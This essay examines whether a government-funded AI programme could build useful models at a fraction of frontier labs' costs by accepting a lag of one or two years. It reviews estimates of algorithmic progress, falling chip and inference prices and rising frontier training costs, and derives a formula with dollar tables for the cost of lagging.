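# Whether a government-funded AI programme could compete with private frontier labs, and how lagging behind them changes the cost

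## The question, and the argument for staying a year or two behind

A few private companies, most of them American, build frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time. These companies are called frontier labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments elsewhere have mostly had to buy access from these firms, and some have started to fund their own models.

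A public programme here means an effort to build general-purpose AI models, paid for mainly by one or more governments, whoever runs it. Two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released such a model, Apertus, in September 2025. Japan and Germany have announced national projects. European countries have agreed to set up a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Lab, with over €1 billion in initial funding and a planned start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

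A billion euros is very little by the standards of the frontier labs. Whether it is enough for a government programme depends on what a model costs to build and how far behind the leaders the government is willing to be.

### How developers build a model, and what they pay for

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set most of them in pre-training, when an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but follows instructions badly, so developers make it usable through post-training. They train it further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its replies and, in recent models, on large sets of problems whose answers can be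 checked, where the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a correct answer.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is six operations per parameter per token. A model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³, or roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens quadruples the compute. The work takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

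Press reports tend to give the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, researchers test changes to the data or design on a small model, then on a larger one, and bet that the trend will hold. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, writes that there is no settled recipe, and that a run can disappoint and the team must dissect it to learn why. Experiments take most of AI labs' compute spending, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Experiments, data generation and final training runs together make up a developer's R&D compute.

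The next cost is inference, which means running the finished model to answer users or do work. Every answer uses chips, so the bill grows with the number of users and continues for as long as the model is in service. Tan, Vincent and colleagues point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) that research funders sometimes pay for training but much more rarely for inference, which leaves many freely available models unusable for most people.

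Compute is the largest item in the one detailed budget for a state-backed frontier lab. In *The Moonshot* (2026), Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that the project would cost about $500 billion over four years, including $275–300 billion for chips and data centres. He warns that his compute figures could be far off, though he trusts the order of magnitude. Compute also strongly affects who can keep up. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI doubts that ingenuity can make up for a tenfold gap.

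MiniMax and Zhipu AI are followers, developers that reach a level of capability some time after the frontier labs. That delay is their lag. Followers have some shortcuts. A government could start from an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights so that anyone can download and run it, instead of starting from nothing. A follower can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model a great many questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with its Claude models.

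### What "compete" can mean

Estimates in this debate run from about $100 million to $500 billion. The low figure comes from *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, a June 2023 piece in Schneier on Security, in which Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders said that one training run for a competitive model would cost at least that much. The high figure is Leicht's estimate for a complete organisation with a far greater ambition. Prices rose in the three years between the two estimates, but most of the gap comes from this difference in what they cover.

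The cost of matching the best model in the world, and continuing to match it, depends on what rivals spend. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's *Three theses on AI value capture* cites an Epoch AI estimate that training a frontier model has become about 2.4 times more expensive each year since 2016. At that rate, a budget that suffices today falls short next year. Garicano and Saa-Requejo add that Meta and xAI are struggling to keep up despite having almost unlimited money.

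A programme could instead try to stay a fixed time behind, say eighteen months. Its models would still have to improve as fast as the frontier labs' models, and its budget would have to grow roughly as fast as theirs, but it would pay for each step later, when the step costs less. Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose something close to this, a coalition that funds an open-weight model "one or two tiers behind the frontier". They measure the lag in tiers rather than months, so it is unclear how long a lag they would accept.

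Or a government may want an adequate model under public control and care little about how far it trails the leaders. The target can then stay fixed, and if a model of a certain quality can help doctors with paperwork or tutor pupils on a provincial curriculum, having one that good costs less every year. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* makes a version of this argument for Australia, where a home-grown model would make losing access to foreign ones an inconvenience rather than a disaster. *Against Comparative Advantage*, by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, likewise supports national models as an "always-on fallback", while access to American frontier models stays the priority. The writer's team had earlier decided that a "BritGPT" would be a poor use of taxpayers' money.

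The goal of providing an adequate model is easily confused with the goal of staying a fixed time behind the frontier. Schneier and Sanders wrote in March 2026 that the Swiss model Apertus was roughly a year or two behind the major corporate models. By 2028 the same model will be three or four years behind, so the Swiss would have to train better successors to keep the gap from growing. A government that promises its citizens to stay a year behind therefore takes on a recurring and growing expense. It can avoid that expense by promising only a decent model, at least until people expect more of a decent model.

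### Whose programme

The United States is in a different position from everyone else who might try. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a national project pooling the country's computing could greatly accelerate AI progress, while costing a smaller share of the economy each year than NASA did during the Apollo programme. The frontier labs are also under American jurisdiction. The hard question for Washington is therefore whether a public lab is wise.

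In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and the former White House official Alex Pascal argue that the federal government should own and run parts of the AI supply chain, which they divide into hardware, cloud infrastructure, data and models, and applications. They also want it to regulate the private industry much as it regulates public utilities. They worry mainly that the state will depend on a few contractors. Because they believe the United States must lead in AI, a planned lag would fit their case badly.

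Middle powers are countries with substantial resources but no frontier lab of their own, such as Germany, Canada or Japan. Leicht thinks none of them could pay for a frontier effort alone. He considers the most likely coalition to be the European Union, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea, and he expects the United States to try to buy off its members one at a time. The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) argues that Britain cannot lead at the frontier, does not have to, and should set up a national open-source laboratory. For middle powers, the lower cost of staying behind the frontier may determine whether they can build anything worthwhile at all.

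### The argument in premises

Schneier and Sanders made the case for that discount most plainly in Schneier on Security's *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026). Put together with what Garicano and Saa-Requejo add, and with the steps that both pairs leave implicit, the argument runs like this:

1. Training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper every year, because chips improve and because researchers find methods that need less compute.
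2. Much of what the frontier labs learn reaches other developers, who need not pay to discover it again.
3. A model that matches the frontier of one or two years ago is still useful for most of what a government and its citizens want from AI.
4. So a public programme that accepts a lag of a year or two can buy most of the benefit for a small fraction of the price.

Falling prices are the best documented part of the argument. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard of accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The relevant evidence is the record of chip prices and of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Chips have lately been the less dependable source of savings. Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that in 2026 rental prices were rising even for older Nvidia chips.

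The claim about prices also depends on the claim about shared knowledge. In an early form of the lag argument, the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) forecast that developers without access to the newest chips would still reach frontier capabilities only two to three years after the leaders, provided that algorithmic improvements "continue to be widely available". A better method makes training cheaper only for those who know it, so if the leaders keep their methods secret, a follower's costs fall more slowly than theirs.

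Epoch AI is sceptical that followers gain much from the leaders' work. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would be strange if copying were nearly free. Knowledge also flows both ways, since rich labs read the papers of poorer ones and hire their researchers. Distillation looks most promising, with savings that may be several-fold. But Epoch AI was asking whether followers can catch up, which depends on whether the leaders benefit from the same tricks. A programme that accepts a lag only needs its own costs to fall, so the objection that knowledge flows both ways doesn't apply to it. The finding about experiments still does, and the most direct check on whether followers benefit is how far behind they actually are and whether that gap is growing.

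Schneier and Sanders assert that a model a year or two behind is "more than adequate for the vast majority of applications", but they don't explain why. Garicano and Saa-Requejo supply a reason. A tax authority looking for fraud can already use a model to cross-reference declarations and flag anomalies. Its work is held back by the need for officials to justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a more capable model does little to help with that.

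The argument for staying a year or two behind is a good one for tax offices, but much weaker where an opponent also has AI. Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, argues that in cyber defence or financial trading there may be no fixed level that counts as good enough, because it depends on how good the opponent's model is. We need evidence about particular uses to know how much of the benefit comes from each kind of use. The argument also depends on what a country would otherwise be using. While American models are on sale to everyone, a public model is partly insurance against losing access to them, a risk that became easier to imagine when the US government moved in June 2026 to cut off a leading model.

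Even if all of this holds, the conclusion does not quite follow. The price of a training run falls every year, but a programme also has to pay for experiments, staff, data centres and inference, and the premises don't guarantee that those costs fall as fast. Inference costs depend mainly on how many people use the model.

Apertus does not fill the gap, though Schneier and Sanders treat it as a demonstration. Switzerland spent a tiny fraction of what corporate labs spend, but by Schneier and Sanders's estimate its model is perhaps a hundred times smaller than the largest commercial ones. This shows that a public body can make a small model cheaply. They offer no test results to show that similar spending would buy the capabilities of last year's frontier.

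The argument also depends on progress continuing at roughly its recent pace. If AI systems speed up AI research, a one-year lag will span more progress than it does now. If progress slows, a given capability will stop getting much cheaper, and a government will gain little by waiting.

### Two objectors

Leicht dismisses anything short of a full frontier effort as "sovereignty theatre", but he does so assuming that frontier AI proves decisive and that the United States proves an unreliable supplier. Elsewhere, in *Import Imperatives*, he is more favourable to lagging models, recommending that middle powers combine national capabilities below the frontier with varied deals to import the best models from abroad. He rejects the idea that a lagging model could replace those imports.

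Glenn Lockwood, who worked in government supercomputing before he moved to the AI infrastructure business, objects on more practical grounds. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, a response to Sitaraman and Pascal, Lockwood (2024) found their hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff" absurd. He thinks higher pay alone will not bring experts into government. They also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers, and without these they will keep leaving for industry. He also thinks the public sector cannot build its own version of everything the AI industry has made. Staying behind makes that second problem easier, since a follower can use the open-source tools and published methods that the industry releases. It helps much less with staffing, because somebody still has to know how to keep thousands of chips working on one training run for two months,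 and the frontier labs are hiring the same people.

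## How fast a given level of AI capability gets cheaper

OpenAI's final training run for GPT-2, an early language model, cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, nanochat, a small project by the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with a training run that cost $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay sceptical of claims about very fast progress, suggests that the factor of 600 might come from cheaper computing (a factor of 6), better learning methods (5), engineering that gets more work out of the same chips (2.5) and better training data (8). These factors multiply because each reduces the cost that remains after the others, giving 6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8 = 600. The writer has never trained a language model and offers the split only as a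 plausibility check. It is still reasonable that data contributes the most, since OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas Karpathy used a collection of educational text that had been prepared far more carefully.

The catch-up rate, d, is the factor by which the cost of training to a fixed level of capability falls in one year. It is the product of two rates:

d = h × a

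The cost of training to a given level of capability falls each year by a factor d, which is h times a. Computing per dollar improves by a factor h each year, and algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor a. If h is 1.4 and a is 3, then d is 4.2, and a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $24 million next year.

The price of using a finished model also falls when companies compete harder and accept thinner margins. A company can halve this price without getting any better at training, so the price is a poor guide to d, even though it is much easier to observe.

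### Chips

Since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing each year after inflation, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). That puts h at about 1.5. But computing per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate new spending. A government that waits a year may therefore save half its chip budget or almost nothing, depending on where that year falls between chip generations. A programme that rents its chips can't count on even the average saving, because rents were rising in 2026.

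Chips alone would make waiting a slow way to save. At 1.5 a year, a 100-fold fall takes more than eleven years.

They help inference more than you would expect from the number of operations alone, because answering users also depends on memory and on how fast chips communicate. According to a November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. That extra improvement does not make training cheaper.

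### Less compute for the same result

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress from the models that developers have built, because nobody can go back to 2020 and train a huge model with the methods of that time. They collect each model's release date, test scores and estimated training compute, and look for the trend over time.

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They measured the performance of models from 2012 to 2023 by how well each one predicted standard collections of text. To separate progress over time from the effect of size, they fitted a statistical model relating performance to the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the date. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, so a was a little under 3. A later calculation on updated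 data gave a very wide 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64. The study covered only pre-training, so it left out the gains developers have since made by training models to reason through problems.

Anson Ho, its first author, now thinks the true figure is higher. In Epoch AI's February 2026 guide to the subject, his best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. He says the guess could easily change. Most other studies in his survey estimate a factor between 3 and 20. He also compares gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, with GPT-3, from 2020. Both used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which implies an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year.

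Part of the uncertainty comes from a statistical shortcut in one of Ho's papers, which assumed that all labs have equally good methods and data at any given date. This is plainly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting it could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine, and Ho concedes that the rebuttal may be devastating.

Improvements to the core learning algorithm probably explain only a small part of these figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that such changes since 2018 add up to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The largest is the "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each token, which contributes a factor of 2 or 3. Five smaller refinements together contribute a factor of less than 1.5.

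If that is right, most of the recent progress comes from data: better filtering of web text, examples that companies pay experts to write, and text that stronger models generate. Anyone can read about a new design in a paper, but frontier labs spend billions on data and don't publish it. A public programme can therefore know every method in use and still need more compute than the labs do to reach the same capability.

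### How fast followers catch up

The studies of algorithmic progress also mix two questions. One is how much further a frontier lab could get with the same compute. The other, which a follower needs answered, is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after somebody first reaches it.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, tried to measure this directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025). He used models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks (standardised tests for AI). For each of a dozen score levels, he picked out the models that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them to estimate how fast the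 compute needed was falling. The median estimate was 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

The individual lines ranged from a factor of about 2 to about 30,000 a year, and the top figure isn't credible. Scher doesn't take his results at face value, and his overall estimate is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

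As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, scored better and took about a tenth of the compute to train, which is equivalent to a roughly 40-fold fall in training compute per year. But the newer model costs more to use, because the price per token is about the same and it writes many more tokens before it answers. A government running the model for millions of people would have to pay that higher inference cost.

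One critic objected that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the whole result. Both are widely thought to have been trained with vast amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next model to reach the same score looks very efficient by comparison. The critic wanted separate figures for catching up with Llama or Grok and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

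Scher recalculated the figures without the two models. The median stayed at 16, and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. At three score levels where neither model set a record, the annual fall had already been 16- to 26-fold. The critic withdrew the claim about Llama and Grok and agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up. For the following year, the critic forecast a 13-fold fall on this measure, and Scher forecast a 20-fold fall.

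Scher was right about the two models, but the critic's other complaints still hold, and they matter more for a public budget. Newer developers tune their models to the benchmarks, and some test questions leak into the training data, so part of the apparent catch-up is better preparation for the tests. Reasoning models get some of their scores from longer thinking at the time of use. Scher's compute figures also mostly leave out post-training, and they exclude the compute used for any stronger model that helped to generate the training data. Excluding the stronger model is fair if a follower can use such models freely. Otherwise, the measured rate is too high for that follower.

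### Gains that appear only at large scale

GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two designs are not very different. Ho finds a gain that large hard to believe, and better data may not be enough to explain it. The other possible explanation is that some improvements increase efficiency more in larger training runs.

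Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested the idea in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times more efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a factor of more than 20,000. Most of that came from the switch to Transformers and from Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. The other changes they tested added little, and their effect was about the same at every size.

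*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact. Its example is a developer who adopted Transformers in 2018 and then only built bigger models. If the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs is ten times larger at the size of a 2025 training run than at the size of a 2018 run, this developer would appear in the usual statistics to have made tenfold algorithmic progress by 2025 without discovering anything.

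The MIT experiments can't settle the matter. They stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the headline factor depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. That factor averages about 2.2-fold a year, well below Ho's best guess of 10-fold. The experiments also left out post-training and took the effect of data from other research. Ho also points out that models improved a good deal in the year to February 2026 although training compute hardly grew, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

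Even so, a small programme should expect to save less than the headline rates suggest. If a new method cuts the cost of a very large run tenfold but a small run only twofold, a programme that trains small models gets the twofold saving. A government that aims for last year's frontier should get closer to the headline rates, because it still needs large runs. But it can't benefit again from the move to Transformers, so any estimate that includes that move overstates what it will save by waiting.

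Small experiments can also be misleading. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. A follower that can find out which methods work at large scale has an advantage, because the frontier labs have already paid for the tests.

### The price of using a model

Inference prices are public, so the evidence on them is better. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, first released in November 2025, worked out what it cost to run whole benchmarks on different models between April 2024 and November 2025. They took the lowest advertised prices from archived web pages and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used. Then they fitted an equation of this form:

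log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

The coefficient β₂ measures how price changes over time at a fixed level of performance, and prices fall by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. On GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, β₂ was about −1.67, so prices fell 5.3-fold a year. On a set of competition mathematics problems, they fell 11.7-fold a year. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the estimate was a 4.7-fold yearly fall, but it rested on only 13 data points, too few to rule out no fall at all.

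These figures cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the ones a careful buyer would choose from. Prices fell more slowly when all models were included.

To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models alone. Any company can host such a model, so nobody can charge much more than the cost of running it. Among these models, prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on both the science and the mathematics tests. Chips accounted for a factor of 1.43, which leaves about 3.2 for algorithmic progress. Prices fell faster among all models, which implies that competition added another factor of about 2.5 in mathematics but only about 1.15 in science.

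The 3 for inference and the 3 that Ho and colleagues found for training measure different things, so one does not confirm the other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes the fall in inference costs mainly to distilling ever-better large models into small ones. Distillation makes each answer cheaper, but somebody still has to train the large model. Developers can also spend more on training to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

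Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that prices fell faster. Their study for Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell slowest for games, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and fastest for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did the same for 0.04 cents.

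The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest just after that level first becomes available, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that this is because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before rivals offer it too. A government that trains its own model never pays that premium, so it should not expect to cut its costs 75-fold by waiting a year.

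### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Models from | Measure of capability | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute for pre-training | 2012–2023 | Predicting text | 3× |
| Epoch AI's guide | Compute for all training | Several studies | Judgement | 10× |
| MIRI | Training compute for catch-up | 2023–2025 | Index of ten benchmarks | 16–60× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of inference | 2024–2025 | Science, mathematics, coding | 5–10× |
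| Roodman and Bye | Price of inference | 2023–2026 | Science, mathematics, games | 13× |

When there are few models to compare, the choice of the first one can greatly change the result. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. The two companies had different methods and budgets, so treating that gap as a month of progress would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, per year. Using longer periods and more models reduces such distortions but doesn't remove them.

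The choice of benchmark matters just as much. Scher's index favours recent tests, including some of software tool use, which hardly anyone trained for in 2023. Older models do badly on these tests, so newer ones look very efficient. The comparison is fair for a government that wants those skills, but it is a weaker guide to how cheaply a newcomer could reproduce everything an older frontier model could do.

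Post-training has brought further gains. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. Ho and Arden Berg estimate the early gain at about a factor of 10 on science and mathematics tests. A study of text prediction doesn't measure this gain, which is a good reason to think that 3 is too low for recent years. But a one-off gain of 10 raises the average much more over two years than over ten, and the next decade may not bring another one.

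Estimates from inference studies also differ because some don't account for how many tokens a model uses per answer. Epoch AI estimated that prices fall 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance, but it compared prices per token, and recent models use far more tokens per answer. Gundlach and colleagues later counted the tokens and found much smaller yearly falls.

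### The thousand-fold projection

Scharre's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (CNAS, 2024) projected that the cost of training to any given level of capability would fall by a factor of roughly 1,000 in five years. He assumed that the compute needed would halve every 8.4 months, following Ho and colleagues, and that computing per dollar would double every 2.1 years. Together these give a d of about 3.7, or a factor of about 730 over five years, which he evidently rounded up.

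GPT-4's final training run cost about $50 million in 2022. Scharre projected that training an equivalent model would cost $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 by 2026.

Computing per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, slightly faster than Scharre assumed. Algorithms seem to have improved much faster than he assumed. In Scher's data, the compute needed to match GPT-4's approximate score fell 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025, or about 150-fold in all. Scharre's assumption implies only a tenfold fall over the same 28 months. A 150-fold cut would reduce GPT-4's $50 million cost to about $330,000 by mid-2025, even before counting cheaper chips.

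That result deserves some suspicion, because one of the models that beat GPT-4 on Scher's index is a version of LG's EXAONE 4.0 with only 1.2 billion parameters. It may well be better than GPT-4 at the mathematics and coding that earn high scores on recent benchmarks, but a model that small can't store nearly as much knowledge about the world. Scharre's figure of $250,000 looks about right, or even cautious, as the price of matching GPT-4's test scores, but too low as the price of a full replacement.

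The nanochat comparison gives a much slower rate of 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, costs fall about 100-fold in five years, a tenth of the 1,000-fold drop Scharre projected. GPT-2 is a small, old model, so this isn't a fair test of the projection for frontier models, but it is a reason not to treat the 1,000-fold figure as a fixed rule.

### A range for the catch-up rate

For planning a public programme, a defensible range for d is 3 to 10, with 5 as a working value.

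The low end fits a programme that gains little from better chips, perhaps because it rents them in a tight market, and whose compute needs fall about threefold a year. The GPT-2 figure of 2.5 is lower, but it covers a period that began before most of the recent gains from data and post-training. The working value of 5 combines a 1.4-fold improvement in chips with a 3.5-fold fall in compute. That fall in compute is somewhat above the old pre-training estimate and within the range from the GPT-3 comparison.

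Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress, combined with recent chip trends, would put d at about 15, and Scher's median would put it above 20. Either value could be right for a follower that wants high benchmark scores, can train freely on the outputs of stronger models and doesn't mind paying more for inference. A government that wants a broadly capable model and has to serve it to the public should not base its budget on either value.

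## How the saving depends on the length of the lag

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train. It inferred from xAI's often vague statements that the run took about 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, and priced each hour at around $2. A second method, which counted electricity and the value the chips lost during the run, gave the same total.

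If the catch-up rate d is 3, a follower could match Grok 4 in December 2026, seventeen months after its release, for about $100 million. The cost would be about $50 million if d is 5 and about $19 million if d is 10.

Those savings are relative to what xAI paid in 2025. The frontier labs have since moved to larger training runs, so the follower's cost is an even smaller share of what a lab pays now. Calculating that share also requires frontier cost growth (f), the factor by which the cost of a frontier training run rises each year.

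### The lag formula

Let F be the cost of a frontier training run today and L the lag in years. L years ago a frontier run cost F / f^L, because the cost has since multiplied by f every year. Matching that old model today costs less than it did then, by a factor of d for each year that has passed. So:

cost of matching the frontier of L years ago = F / (f × d)^L

If f is 2.4 and d is 3, f × d is 7.2. With a one-year lag, a training run then costs 1/7.2 as much as a frontier run, or about 14%. With a two-year lag, it costs 1/7.2² as much, or about 2%. If d is 10, the figures are about 4% and 0.2%.

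This illustration is only as accurate as its two rates. The previous section put d between 3 and 10. The evidence on f is somewhat better because it concerns money and chips rather than capability.

### How fast frontier runs get more expensive

The figure of 2.4 comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers studied 45 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. They calculated the cost of each final training run by adding the cost of electricity to the value the chips lost during the run. Costs rose 2.4-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. When they used cloud rental prices instead, costs were about twice as high but grew at almost the same rate, 2.6-fold a year. Growth was 2.9-fold a year when they left out models trained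 on Google's own chips, whose production cost they had to estimate.

Newer figures are mostly higher. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Its other trends imply a similar rate of about 3.3-fold (5 ÷ 1.5), since training compute grows about fivefold a year while the amount of computing a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold.

A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that the cost of the most expensive known training run rose about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026. That seems to be slower growth, at only about twofold a year, but the line can rise only when someone estimates the cost of a bigger run, and the largest run Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4. If Grok 4 set the record in July 2025, the tenfold rise took 28 months, or about 2.7-fold a year.

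The cost of a frontier training run may grow more slowly from here. In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, the supercomputing researcher Satoshi Matsuoka (2026) expects it to rise from roughly $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030, or 1.9- to 2.2-fold a year. He assumes that the labs will increase their training compute only 2.5-fold a year, half the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2020.

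One source of growth looks close to its limit. Frontier labs have been making their training runs about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense. The labs should reach that length around 2027. If they don't buy extra chips to compensate, an f of 3.5 would fall to about 2.5.

Total spending on compute, including inference, has been growing at least as fast as the cost of single runs. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

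*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, University of Surrey, 2026) uses a range of 2 to 3.5 for the cost of staying at the leading edge, which covers nearly all the estimates here. It concludes that small and middle powers can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace. The examples below use 2.4, which is probably on the low side for the last few years and may be about right for the next few.

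A higher f makes lagging look cheaper. At an f of 3.5 and a d of 3, a one-year lag costs 9.5% of a frontier run, down from 14%. But if F is already higher because of that growth, the follower still spends the same number of dollars, because the cost of matching Grok 4 doesn't depend on how much the labs spend on its successors.

### What it comes to in dollars

For a frontier run at the end of 2026, $1.5 billion is a reasonable guess. It is Matsuoka's figure, and it also lies between the two figures that come from letting Grok 4's $490 million grow for a year, $1.2 billion at an f of 2.4 and $1.7 billion at 3.5. With f at 2.4, the final training run would then cost a follower:

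| Lag | d = 3 | d = 5 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 37% ($560 million) | 29% ($430 million) | 20% ($310 million) |
| 1 year | 14% ($210 million) | 8% ($125 million) | 4% ($63 million) |
| 18 months | 5% ($78 million) | 2.4% ($36 million) | 0.9% ($13 million) |
| 2 years | 2% ($29 million) | 0.7% ($10 million) | 0.2% ($2.6 million) |

Most of the saving comes from the first year of lag. If d is 3, being one year behind rather than level with the frontier saves about $1.3 billion, and a second year saves another $180 million. The uncertainty about d also matters more as the lag grows. At six months, the highest estimate in the table is less than twice the lowest, and at two years it is eleven times the lowest.

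An older case gives a rough check on the formula. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. By then OpenAI was training GPT-4, which Cottier and colleagues estimate cost about $40 million. Mosaic's price was therefore about 1% of the cost of a frontier run, for a lag of about two years. The formula with a d of 3 predicts 2%. The comparison is loose, because only the GPT-3 figure is a cloud price, but the formula gets the order of magnitude right.

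### When the follower learns the methods late

So far the follower has known every method that the frontier labs use today. In practice it finds out some time afterwards, and that time is the knowledge delay (k). A follower with a lag of L years then benefits from only L − k years of cheaper training:

cost = F / (f^L × d^(L − k))

If the lag and the delay are both one year, the follower knows how the labs built the model it is trying to match, but nothing newer. The exponent of d is then zero, so the only saving comes from the factor f, and the run costs F / 2.4, or about 42% of a frontier run. For a $1.5 billion frontier run, that is $625 million instead of $210 million.

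Writing the same formula as F × d^k / (f × d)^L makes the effect of secrecy easier to see. Each year of delay in learning the labs' methods multiplies the cost by d, whatever the lag. At a d of 3, a one-year delay raises the cost of a two-year lag from 2% to 6% of a frontier run, or about $87 million, which is still cheap. With a six-month lag, the same delay raises the cost to 112%, more than the frontier lab pays, because the follower is trying to match a model whose methods it hasn't learned yet. A programme that expects to be cut off from the labs' methods should therefore plan on a longer lag.

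Pilz and colleagues give reasons to think that the delay has grown. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but disclosed almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that by then such knowledge spread mainly when employees changed companies.

This version of the formula is too harsh in one respect, because secrecy doesn't affect the price of chips. The delay applies only to algorithmic progress (a), not to computing per dollar (h):

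cost = F / (f^L × h^L × a^(L − k))

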